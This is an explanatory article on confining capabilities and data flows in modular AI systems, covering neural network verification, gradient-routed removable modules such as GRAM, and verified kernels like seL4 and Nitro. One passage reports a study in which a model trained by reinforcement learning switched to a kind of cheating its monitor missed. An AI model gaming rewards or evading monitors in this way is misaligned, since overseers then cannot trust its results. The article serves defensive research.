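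The builder can still ask how strong the influence is. Let f be the output of a network, x the input that may influence it, and y the input that should not. The boundary then becomes a bound on a difference:

for all x, y and y′: |f(x, y) − f(x, y′)| ≤ ε

Setting ε to 0 gives noninterference again. A small positive ε permits some influence, which may be acceptable if the output is a risk score and the firm acts only on large changes.

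The builder can prove this by self-composition, which joins two copies of f into one larger network. Both copies receive the same x, but one receives y and the other y′, and a final operation subtracts their outputs. The builder then has to prove that the result always lies between −ε and ε.

### Bounding a small network

For example, let f(x, y) = ReLU(x + 0.1y), where x is between 0 and 1 and y is between −1 and 1. ReLU, a common function in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged.

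The simplest method is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each operation's result in turn. The sum x + 0.1y lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so f lies between 0 and 1.1. The same bounds hold for both copies, so their outputs differ by at most 1.1.

That bound is correct but far too loose. To reach it, the first copy would need x = 1 and the second x = 0, although both copies receive the same x. If the verifier subtracts the sums before it computes any ranges, x cancels:

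(x + 0.1y) − (x + 0.1y′) = 0.1(y − y′)

This is at most 0.2 in size, and ReLU never increases the gap between two numbers, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.2. The example x = 0.5, y = 1 and y′ = −1 reaches this limit, with outputs of 0.6 and 0.4. If the firm had set ε to 0.5, the separate intervals would have failed to prove a boundary that holds.

In a large network, linear bound propagation finds such cancellations automatically. Instead of a range, the verifier gives each neuron two linear formulas in the inputs, one that is never below its value and one that is never above it. Sums and matrix products preserve these formulas exactly. ReLU bends at zero, so the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines. For an input z between −0.1 and 1.1, the line (11/12)(z + 0.1) lies on or above ReLU, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below it. With α = 11/12, the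 difference between the copies satisfies:

f(x, y) − f(x, y′) ≤ (11/12)(x + 0.1y + 0.1) − (11/12)(x + 0.1y′)

= (11/12)(0.1 + 0.1(y − y′)) ≤ 0.275

Again x cancels, and the bound falls from 1.1 to 0.275. The choice of α matters, because α = 0 would leave x in the formula and give a bound of about 1.1 again. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, that optimises these slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that tightens the bound.

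To close the remaining gap between 0.275 and 0.2, the verifier uses branch and bound. A ReLU only needs approximating when its input could have either sign, so the verifier splits the problem into cases in which the sign is known. The two copies here contain one ReLU each, which gives four cases:

| Input in first copy | Input in second copy | Largest value of f(x, y) − f(x, y′) |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 0.2, because the difference is 0.1(y − y′) |
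| negative | negative | 0, because both outputs are zero |
| positive | negative | 0.2, because x < −0.1y′, so the first output is below 0.1(y − y′) |
| negative | positive | below 0, because only the second output is positive |

The largest value is exactly 0.2. The same argument with the copies swapped gives a lower limit of −0.2. In larger problems, the verifier recomputes its bounds after every split, drops the cases that already satisfy the property, and splits the others further. If it finds an input that violates the property, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

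### Why exact verification is hard

Each ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative can double the number of cases to check, so a network with n of them may have 2ⁿ cases. Self-composition can raise this to 2²ⁿ because it uses two copies of the network. Good bounds eliminate most cases early, but probably no algorithm can always avoid exponential growth, because exact verification is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would also solve many famous problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

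One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, makes the connection concrete. It consists of networks that encode 3-SAT, a standard problem of this class. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test this clause:

ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

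The neuron outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Other neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, so the property can exclude them. The network can then reach a certain output exactly when the clauses have a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether that output is reachable would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

Deciding whether one input can influence the output is just as hard. One can add to such a network an input y and a final neuron that passes y to the output only if the other inputs satisfy every clause. Then y can influence the output exactly when the clauses have a solution.

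NP-hardness describes the worst case, though, and many individual problems are manageable. In 2025, three verifiers solved all 100 SAT ReLU problems, which had up to 100 variables.

### What verifiers achieve in competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which verifiers answer thousands of questions about networks on rented machines of equal cost. For each question, a verifier has to prove a property or find a counterexample within a time limit. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered in 2025, one of which withdrew, and that the questions came from 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The networks had between 100 and 138 million parameters. They issued collision warnings for aircraft, estimated the remaining life of aircraft parts, predicted power flows in electricity grids, and classified malware, sentences and images. Each benchmark normally had six hours in total,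 so most questions had a limit of seconds or minutes. The results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on four of the regular benchmarks show how difficulty varies:

| Task | Parameters per network | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Images, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 seconds | 129 of 200 |
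| Images, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 175 of 200 |

Over the whole regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 questions, or 95%, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Sentence classification supplied 1,080 of the questions, and without them the share solved falls to 92%. These rates don't predict how a verifier would do on a builder's own network, because the people who set the questions choose their difficulty. For both image benchmarks in the table, they had removed the questions that a simple linear method could prove.

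The sentence benchmark is the closest to the invoice assistant, but its proofs do not cover a language model. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small classifier that reads them. It checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. In 647 of the 1,080 boxes, the classifier gives a wrong answer at some point, although that point may not correspond to any real sentence. The benchmark paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters in front of larger models. The firm could filter incoming invoices this way, but the step from text to numbers would remain unproved.

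The competition grew in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports 13 verifiers, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won again, answering 3,164 of 3,373 regular questions (94%). The largest network still had 138 million parameters. A deliberately simple entry, SuperSimple, searched for counterexamples and used linear bounds without splitting problems into cases (branch and bound). It produced 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN produced 1,982. Some of this gap may reflect hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but much of it presumably comes from the lack of branch and bound.

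The 2026 edition also made self-composition easier to express. The old file format for properties could not refer to several applications of the same network, so comparing two runs required merging both copies into one network first. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one property. Ladner and colleagues report that all the regular benchmarks are now available in the new format and that a few extended ones are available only in it.

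### Verifiers that get it wrong

A verifier is part of the trusted computing base, and several of the competitors made mistakes. The α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark called SoundnessBench to catch such mistakes. In 2025 it had 50 questions, each with a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof indicated a bug. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but CORA reported 18 proofs and NeuralSAT reported 12. On the 100-class image benchmark, NNV reported proofs of 190 of the 200 properties, but α,β-CROWN had counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's results were false. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain the conflict.

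Under the main scoring rules of 2025, the teams lost no points for any of these claims. When the organisers also rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding, they counted 20 results from CORA, 19 from NNV and 17 from NeuralSAT as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, but none from α,β-CROWN. The tolerance was necessary because computers round numbers differently, so a counterexample found on one machine sometimes failed on another. Rounding can also invalidate proofs. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, so a boundary they prove by a tiny margin might fail on the hardware that runs the network.

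Errors continued in 2026, when the organisers counted 94 such results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A new entry, Agate, had 955, partly because of a bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 questions and the organisers counted no such results from it, even though its developers had an AI coding tool, Claude Code, write it in about two months. A clean record in a competition does not prove that a verifier is correct. It would be better for verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

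### The distance to language models

The largest model in the study by Han and colleagues has 123 billion parameters, about 900 times as many as the largest network in the competition. Frontier models are probably larger, but their developers rarely publish the figure. One benchmark tests verifiers on transformers, the type of network behind language models. Its designers considered transformers so hard to verify that they used only two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The 123-billion-parameter model is more than 1.6 million times as large as any of these transformers.

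Parameter counts also make the verifiers look more capable than they are, because the difficulty depends on how many inputs can vary and by how much. Some of the competition's image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The 138-million-parameter network takes 150,528 pixel values, but each question concerns only small changes to a single image, in some cases to a single pixel. A boundary around the Reader would have to hold for every possible invoice. The competition's benchmark on control systems does include properties that must hold for every allowed input, but its networks have two to six inputs and at most 4,000 parameters.

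More computing time helps only up to a point. In one benchmark from the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 questions about an image classifier, and it ran out of time on 6.6% of them. With a wider version of the same classifier, it ran out of time on 14.3%. Widening also increased the timeouts in a second comparison but made no difference in a third, where the permitted changes to the image were larger. These classifiers had been trained specifically to be easy to verify, unlike general-purpose language models.

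The graph proof avoids this growth because it ignores how strongly an operation responds to its inputs. It visits each operation once and stores one small label for each number, so the compute it needs grows roughly in proportion to that needed to run the model. If the number of ReLUs doubles, the label analysis takes about twice as long, whereas the number of cases for branch and bound may be squared. A graph proof also remains valid after retraining as long as the graph and its fixed indices stay the same, while a proof about weights has to be repeated after every update. However, a graph proof shows only whether a path exists, not whether an existing path is harmless. Proving a boundary inside a network the size of today's language models therefore requires a graph with no path from one part to the other.

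## Training a network so that a capability stays in one module

A builder can cut every path from a block of weights to the rest of a network by multiplying the block's output by zero. This zero, called a mask, makes a graph proof easy even in a very large model. Suppose the firm masks a block that it intended to hold the Reader's coding skill. The proof then shows that the block has no effect on the output, but not that the Reader cannot write code, because the rest of the network may have learnt to code too.

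Ordinary training is likely to spread a capability across both its intended module and the shared weights. Suppose a toy model predicts (c + u)x, where c is a weight that all tasks share, u is a weight in the code block, and x is a feature that occurs only in code. If the right answer is x, the model is correct whenever c + u = 1. Both weights affect the prediction equally, so training changes them by equal amounts, and if they start at zero, they both end at 0.5. Masking the code block then removes only half of the capability. If code examples changed only u, training would end with c = 0 and u = 1, and masking the block would remove all of the capability.

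Researchers usually compare these methods with data filtering, which leaves unwanted material, such as code, out of the training data. But a firm that wants five combinations of skills has to train five models. Unlearning takes less computation because it adjusts a finished model until it performs badly on the unwanted material, but a little fine-tuning (further training) often brings the skill back.

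### Choosing which weights learn from which data

In each training step, a network makes a prediction, works backwards from the error to find how each weight contributed to it (the gradients), and adjusts the weights accordingly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, changed the backward part. If g_v is the gradient that reaches an operation v, their rule for each training example is:

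g_v = Σ_u α(v,u) · g_u · ∂u/∂v

The sum runs over the operations u that use v's output, and the builder chooses the factors α. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training. Setting one to 0 stops the example from changing any weights through that connection, but the prediction still uses the whole network.

Cloud and colleagues added neurons to a small model trained on children's stories, routed words from stories that mention forests or trees to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. When they labelled only some of the forest stories, this method removed more of the topic than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories. They attribute the advantage to an effect called absorption. In the toy model, labelled code examples bring u to 1. The model then predicts unlabelled code correctly too, which leaves no error for c to learn from. With filtering,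 an unlabelled forest story stays in the training data and the whole model learns from it.

The method isolated virology less cleanly in a model with 700 million parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, including "virus" and "DNA", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons increased the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, more on ordinary web text than on virology. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and tried to restore the virology with two documents. The loss ended 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on web text, so some of the removal lasted.

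In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocks gradients at the neurons' outputs, which distorts the gradients of other weights and still lets some shared weights learn from the restricted data. For restricted data, the new version computes all gradients, then sets those of the shared weights to zero just before the update. For some of the general data, it also switches off the dedicated weights during prediction, so that the network learns to work without them. It trains normally on examples with uncertain labels.

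Shilov and colleagues used this to confine biology in a 254-million-parameter model of Wikipedia. They dedicated one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer to biology, deleted them after training, and counted the fine-tuning steps needed to bring the model's biology back to the level of an ordinary model:

| Method | Steps to recover |
|---|---|
| Unlearning (a method called RMU) | 50 |
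| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The price was about 5% more computation for the same performance on general topics.

They also measured how much unlabelled data leaks into the shared weights. In a model of English and Spanish stories, they left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. Larger models leaked less, but the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

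### GRAM and its batch rules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable parts with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP, which processes each token separately. GRAM keeps this MLP as the core and adds a smaller one beside it for each restricted domain. If h_in is the input to this part of the layer, its output is:

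h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in)

Here E₁ is the core, and its switch m₁ is always 1. The other E_i are the auxiliary modules, and the operator turns each one on or off by setting m_i to 1 or 0. During training, the label on the data decides which parts compute and which parts learn:

- On an auxiliary batch, such as virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the batch. The core learns from it only with probability p_as, and so do the attention layers and all the other shared weights.
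- On a core batch of general text, the core always computes and learns. With probability p_cr, one randomly chosen module joins in and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.

To compare results across domains, Roland and colleagues use the compute ratio. It measures a model against a baseline, which is an ordinary model trained on all the data. Let L(s) be the baseline's loss on a domain after s training steps. Then:

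compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the baseline)

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and another model predicts virology text as well as the baseline did at step 6,000. The second model has a compute ratio of 0.6 on virology. Loss falls fastest early in training, so this model may predict only slightly worse than the baseline, and a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that it has 60% of the baseline's skill.

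The choice of p_as trades isolation against quality. Roland and colleagues varied it in a model of children's stories, with p_cr at 0.5:

| Compute ratio on | p_as = 0 | p_as = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics with their module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics with their module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Topics with their module off, after fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

A higher p_as lets the shared weights learn from more data, which improves every skill, including those the operator wants to remove. Even at p_as = 0, the removed topics score 0.69, presumably because the other stories use mostly the same language.

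Even with p_as set to 0, the restricted data can still affect the core, because a module that joins a core batch changes the prediction and therefore what the core learns. The builder could prevent this by setting p_cr to 0 as well, but then the core works less well with modules on. The story model's ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off and 0.87 with one on.

### How GRAM compares with data filtering

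The main story experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and two million stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Roland and colleagues tested the core alone and the core with each module in turn. For comparison, they trained five filtered models and applied an unlearning method, MaxEnt, to the baseline:

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
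|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

On one forgotten topic, stories with a deadline, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. In one example, the model was given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home. It continued the story with a small alien when the alien module was on and with tiny robots in the fields when the module was off.

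A larger experiment used real dual-use material, which has both beneficial and harmful uses. The model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. It also trained on 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each subject had its own module of 49 million parameters. GRAM's performance was close to that of five filtered models on general, retained and forgotten data, and it used a fifth of the training computation. The operator could also turn a module partly on by adjusting its weight. As the virology module's weight rose from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose steadily to about 0.98, while performance on general data stayed the same.

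Roland and colleagues tested whether the removal would last by fine-tuning each model on 512 sequences from each forgotten domain, about half a million tokens. GRAM and the filtered models resisted the fine-tuning about equally well, but MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

LoRA did about as well as GRAM in this experiment. It trains the core on general data only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each restricted domain. If the labels are right, the frozen core cannot depend on the restricted data, which is an advantage for a builder who wants a proof. GRAM was better at combining capabilities. Its virology score stayed the same with all four modules on, while LoRA's scores generally fell when several add-ons were on together. Four GRAM modules can therefore give 16 combinations from one training run.

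GRAM also did better when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA had to treat the unlabelled data as general text, and both scored 0.85 on the forgotten domains. GRAM trained on the unlabelled data with every module on and scored 0.60 on those domains. It scored 0.96 on general data, against 0.99 for filtering. Absorption would explain GRAM's advantage, but Roland and colleagues have not tested this directly. They removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would tend to miss particular kinds of document.

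### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with virology as the retained domain. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on forgotten domains fell as the models grew, and fine-tuning recovered less. They suggest this is because a small baseline mostly learns general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text, while a large baseline also learns details of each domain that general text does not supply.

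This trend is less reassuring than it looks because, as Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post about the work, the larger models are still better than the smaller ones at the forgotten capabilities. The larger models fall further behind the baseline only because the baseline has improved even more.

The recovery test also became easier to pass as the models grew, because it always used about half a million tokens. That is roughly 22% of the training data for one domain at the smallest model size but 0.2% at the largest. An attacker who wanted to restore virology in a large model would have no reason to stop at half a million tokens.

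Roland and colleagues also ran each method only once at 2 billion parameters and once at 5 billion. The 5-billion GRAM model scored unexpectedly high on retained virology. They attribute this to a change in how the training code combined gradients, which they had not offset by adjusting another setting.

### Confining computation and confining capability

A module provably contributes nothing when its switch m_i is 0, because the term m_i E_i(h_in) in the formula is then zero for every input and any module weights. This is true in every layer, so changing the module's weights cannot change the model's output.

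The proof assumes that the switch stays at 0 and that the software follows the formula. Deleting the module is safer than multiplying by zero, because nobody can switch a deleted module back on, and because infinity times zero in computer arithmetic gives an error value instead of zero.

No such proof shows that the capability is gone. That claim rests on a measurement, which is valid only for the texts tested and the effort made to recover the capability. In the dual-use experiment, this effort was up to 200 passes over 512 sequences. The result is little evidence about an attacker who has 50,000 sequences or who puts the missing knowledge into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to such prompts, as data filtering is.

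Roland and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker would recover part of a removed capability, but say the same should be expected of filtered models, which never saw the data. This is a good defence of GRAM as a substitute for filtering that takes less compute, but it means that filtering does not guarantee that a model lacks a skill. The firm wanted a Reader that cannot write code, and showing that the Reader matches a filtered model does not establish that.

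Leaving data out of training does not always prevent a model from learning the facts in it. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) used a related method to train a model on about six million Wikipedia articles, giving each article its own combination of neurons that could be turned off. Turning off an article's neurons removed many of the facts found only in that article. The model still predicted other such facts correctly, and so did a model retrained without the article, presumably because both could infer them from the remaining articles.

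### Entangled capabilities and other limits

The first limitation Roland and colleagues list is entanglement. If a capability the operator wants to remove overlaps heavily with one it wants to keep, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. In the toy model, suppose the feature x also occurs in arithmetic, which the firm needs for adding up invoices. Arithmetic examples then bring the shared weight c to 1, so the core can handle code without the block and the mask removes nothing. If the firm routes arithmetic to the block as well, the mask removes both skills. Cloud and colleagues say that gradient routing does not avoid this conflict, though it may allow a better compromise than filtering.

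Armstrong and colleagues found an overlap between code and arithmetic, which makes this a realistic problem for the Reader. The GRAM experiment tested an easier case. It removed only Lisp and kept the other programming languages in the core, so it does not show that a module can hold all of a model's coding skill.

All the GRAM results are measurements of loss, which may not show whether a model can complete a harmful task. Roland and colleagues have not tested models above 5 billion parameters, and they do not know whether the separation survives instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

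Some evidence suggests that routing can work in later training, although it comes from models with ordinary pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) routed examples of cheating into a removable adapter while training a model of 8 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Their monitor detected only one kind of cheating. When they penalised that kind, the model learnt another and used it on about 26% of problems. With routing, deleting the adapter reduced all kinds of cheating to nearly zero.

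Ward and colleagues also warn that useful skills may end up in the adapter and be lost when it is removed, or that cheating the monitor misses may stay in the remaining weights. They call their evidence for absorption weak, because the gradients in their exploratory tests did not separate as clearly as those Shilov and colleagues measured.

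## Proving the software that isolates modules from each other

Even if nobody can show what the Reader has learnt, the firm can limit what the Reader's program has access to. It can run the Reader, the Planner and the Payer in separate processes or virtual machines, and give each one only the memory and channels its job requires. The boundaries then depend on the software that controls the machine's memory. That software is ordinary code, so engineers can prove how it behaves whatever models run on it.

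Such proofs are practical only for small programs. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (Heiser, 2026) applies a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines and concludes that these systems contain thousands of faults. A microkernel keeps only the code that needs the processor's full privileges and moves file systems, networking and device drivers into ordinary processes. The seL4 microkernel has about 10,000 to 12,000 lines and was the first kernel to have its code proved correct.

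### How a small kernel confines untrusted modules

Whenever a program reads or writes memory, the processor looks up the address in a page table, which lists the memory the program may use. If the address is not listed, the processor stops the access and hands control to the kernel. Only the kernel can change page tables, so the Reader cannot give itself access to the Payer's memory. A hypervisor keeps a second table beneath the one each virtual machine manages itself. An attacker who controls everything inside a virtual machine can still reach only the memory listed in that second table.

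In seL4, a program needs an access token for everything it does outside its own computation. Each token identifies one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel, and lists what the holder may do with that object. Operating-system engineers call these tokens capabilities, a term unrelated to a model's skills. The kernel stores the tokens, so programs cannot forge them. The firm would give the Reader tokens for its own memory and for one channel to the orchestrator, but none for the bank connection.

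Klein's *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems* describes a device that uses this design to connect a terminal to either of two secret networks. Nothing may pass between the networks. Traffic goes through a router, a copy of Linux with about a million lines of unverified code. To switch networks, a manager program of about 2,000 lines shuts the router down, clears the network cards, and starts a new copy of Linux that can reach only the other network. No copy ever has access to both networks, so the safety argument relies on the kernel and the manager but not on Linux. When Klein wrote the paper, his team had not yet proved that its simplified model of the device matched the detailed configuration. The firm could copy the design by starting a fresh Reader for each supplier, so that nothing from one supplier's invoice carries over to the next supplier's.

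### From specification to code

To prove a kernel correct, engineers first write a specification in formal logic that describes what each call does. They then prove refinement, which means that the code never does anything the specification forbids. For every starting state s and every sequence of events e:

behaviours(code, s, e) ⊆ behaviours(specification, s, e)

Suppose a specification says that a request for memory returns some unused page. Code refines this specification if it always returns the lowest-numbered unused page, but not if it sometimes returns a page that is in use.

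Klein's team proved refinement for seL4 in two stages with Isabelle/HOL, the proof checker that Dongol also used. The first stage connects the abstract specification to a detailed design, most of which corresponds one-to-one with the C code. The second connects that design to the C code. The proof rules out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows and memory leaks. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4, reports in *Proof Statistics* that 160 bugs were found in the C code. Testing and student projects found 16 before verification of the C code began, and the verification found the other 144.

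### From correct code to isolation

A kernel can follow its specification and still leak information if the specification permits the leak. The seL4 engineers therefore also proved integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is an access statement that a running program can change only what its tokens authorise, and a single run can violate it. Confidentiality is a flow statement, so the proof has to compare pairs of runs.

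Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement*, divided the system into partitions, such as one for each module, with a policy that lists which partition may send information to which. Let s and t be two reachable states, and let r be the partition that is running. Write s ~p t if everything that partition p may observe is the same in both states. The proof rests on a condition about a single step, which must hold for every partition p:

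s ~p t and s ~scheduler t and (r may send to p ⇒ s ~r t) ⇒ s′ ~p t′

Here s′ and t′ are the states one step later. For example, let r be the Payer and p the Reader, and let the bank balance be 3,000 euros in s and 90,000 in t. The policy does not let the Payer send to the Reader, so the Payer's data may differ between the two states. After the Payer's step, the Reader must still observe no difference. The integrity proof covers this case by showing that the Payer cannot change anything the Reader can observe. Applying the condition repeatedly covers runs of any length.

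Murray and colleagues describe the proofs for permitted channels as among the most challenging of the whole effort. If the Reader may notify the orchestrator but not the reverse, the Reader must not learn from its own call whether the orchestrator was waiting. They therefore had to check every internal state the channel could be in and show that the sender saw the same result each time.

The step from specification to code was also difficult. Refinement removes permitted runs, and Clarkson and Schneider showed that this can break a flow property. If the specification lets the code pick any unused page, the code could pick one according to a secret. Murray and colleagues avoided this by removing from the specification every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. This took about 23 person-months, and the information-flow proof took another 26 and ran to 27,756 lines. The theorem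 then held for all 8,830 lines of C in the kernel at the time.

The proof also uncovered a leak that nobody had explicitly considered. seL4 deletes an object when a program deletes the last token for it. If the Reader and the Payer both hold tokens for a shared channel, the effect of the Reader deleting its token depends on whether the Payer still has one. Murray and colleagues closed this leak by requiring a spare copy of every such token in a place that no partition can reach. The last token is then never deleted, but the builder can no longer remove a channel while the system is running.

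Proofs like these have to be extended for each type of processor. The original covered older 32-bit Arm chips, and a proof for RISC-V, an open processor design, followed. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that in 2026 Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm. According to *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), this was hard because some processor registers, such as those for floating-point numbers, can keep their contents when the kernel switches programs. If the Payer left the balance in such a register and the Reader ran next, the Reader could read it, so the proof had to rule this out.

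### How large the proof was

Published figures for seL4 differ mainly because they count different things. Heiser untangles some of them in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, a post on his blog, microkerneldude:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 8,700 lines of C | The whole kernel in 2009, apart from 600 lines of assembly code |
| 7,500 lines of C | The part that the 2009 proof covered |
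| 200,000 lines of proof | The 2009 proof, including lines that software generated |
| 165,000 lines of proof | The lines that people wrote |
| Over a million lines of proof | All the seL4 proofs by 2026 |
| 25 person-years | The whole project, including tools, exploratory work and discarded models |
| 20 person-years | The 2009 proof with its reusable libraries |
| 11 or 12 person-years | The proof of the kernel alone |

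*Proof Statistics* describes all 200,000 lines as manually written, but Heiser cites the original 2009 paper for the lower figure. His correction is more credible because it is more specific, although his own 2026 article again gives 200,000 without distinguishing the manually written lines from the rest.

People often compare verification projects by dividing the lines of proof by the lines of code. seL4 needed 19 lines of proof per line of code, and SeKVM, a verified research hypervisor, needed 6.4. Heiser calls the ratio meaningless because it ignores how much each team proved. He gives the example of a function that sorts a list. It is fairly easy to prove that the output is in order and has the right length. A proof that the output also contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, is much longer, although the code is the same.

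The size of the specification is a better guide to the length of the proof. Heiser cites a 2015 study by Matichuk and colleagues, which found that a proof's length grows roughly with the square of the length of the statement being proved. seL4's specification has 4,900 lines and SeKVM's has 1,700, so by this rule seL4's proof should be about 8 times as long as SeKVM's, and it is 7 times as long. The rule is only rough, since CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has a shorter specification than SeKVM but a proof four times as long.

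Quadratic growth is a strong argument for modules. If a specification of size n costs n² to verify, splitting it into k equal parts reduces the cost to:

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Verifying a program as ten modules would then take a tenth of the effort of verifying it whole. The actual reduction is smaller, because engineers must also specify the interfaces between the modules and prove that the modules work together. seL4 itself does not split well, since nearly everything in it depends on everything else. The programs that run on top of it are more promising. Heiser's group is building an operating system on seL4, called LionsOS, in which most components have fewer than 500 lines. Because the kernel enforces their interfaces, engineers can verify the components one at a time, and early trials suggest that automated tools can do this verification.

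### Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon has applied the same approach to commercial cloud servers. Its Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program beneath the company's larger hypervisor on machines with Graviton5 processors. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the hypervisor can reach a customer's memory, processor registers and devices only through the engine's narrow interface. As long as the engine works correctly, a fault in the hypervisor should therefore not expose customer data.

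Amazon's engineers designed the Nitro Isolation Engine for verification from the start. They wrote it in a subset of Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors, and defined the meaning of that subset in Isabelle/HOL (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines in December 2025. By 2026 they had grown to about 330,000, according to Chong, Dockins and colleagues in *Nitro Isolation Engine: Formally Verifying a Production Hypervisor*. Because these totals include models, they are not comparable with seL4's 165,000 lines.

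Chong and colleagues report three main results:

- Functional correctness: each verified operation does what its specification says, always finishes, and causes no memory or runtime errors.
- Integrity: operations on one virtual machine do not affect another's private state.
- Confidentiality: if an observer cannot tell two states of the system apart, the observer still cannot do so after the next operation, except through information that the specification deliberately releases.

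The exception is a form of declassification, which no hypervisor can avoid entirely. For example, a virtual machine that asks to power off has to reveal that request. Anyone who relies on the confidentiality theorem therefore also needs to read the list of permitted releases.

So far, the proofs cover the engine's core calls that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, as well as power management, several utility calls and some of the handling of failed memory accesses. They do not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, such as network cards and graphics processors. Saidi calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but this is best read as a claim about the verified calls. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

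### What the proofs take for granted

Both projects trust the hardware. The theorems no longer apply if a processor does not follow its manual, or if an attacker can flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory (a Rowhammer attack). Amazon also trusts the Rust compiler. The seL4 engineers have partly removed the need to trust the C compiler by using a tool that proves the compiled program matches the C code. But Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists this result only for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V, so a builder who uses seL4 on 64-bit Arm still has to trust the compiler.

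The seL4 proofs also assume that the boot code and a few hundred lines of assembly are correct. They apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, but most servers have many. Amazon's engine has to handle several cores at once, and Mulligan reports separate proofs, made with other tools, for the locks and barriers that coordinate the cores.

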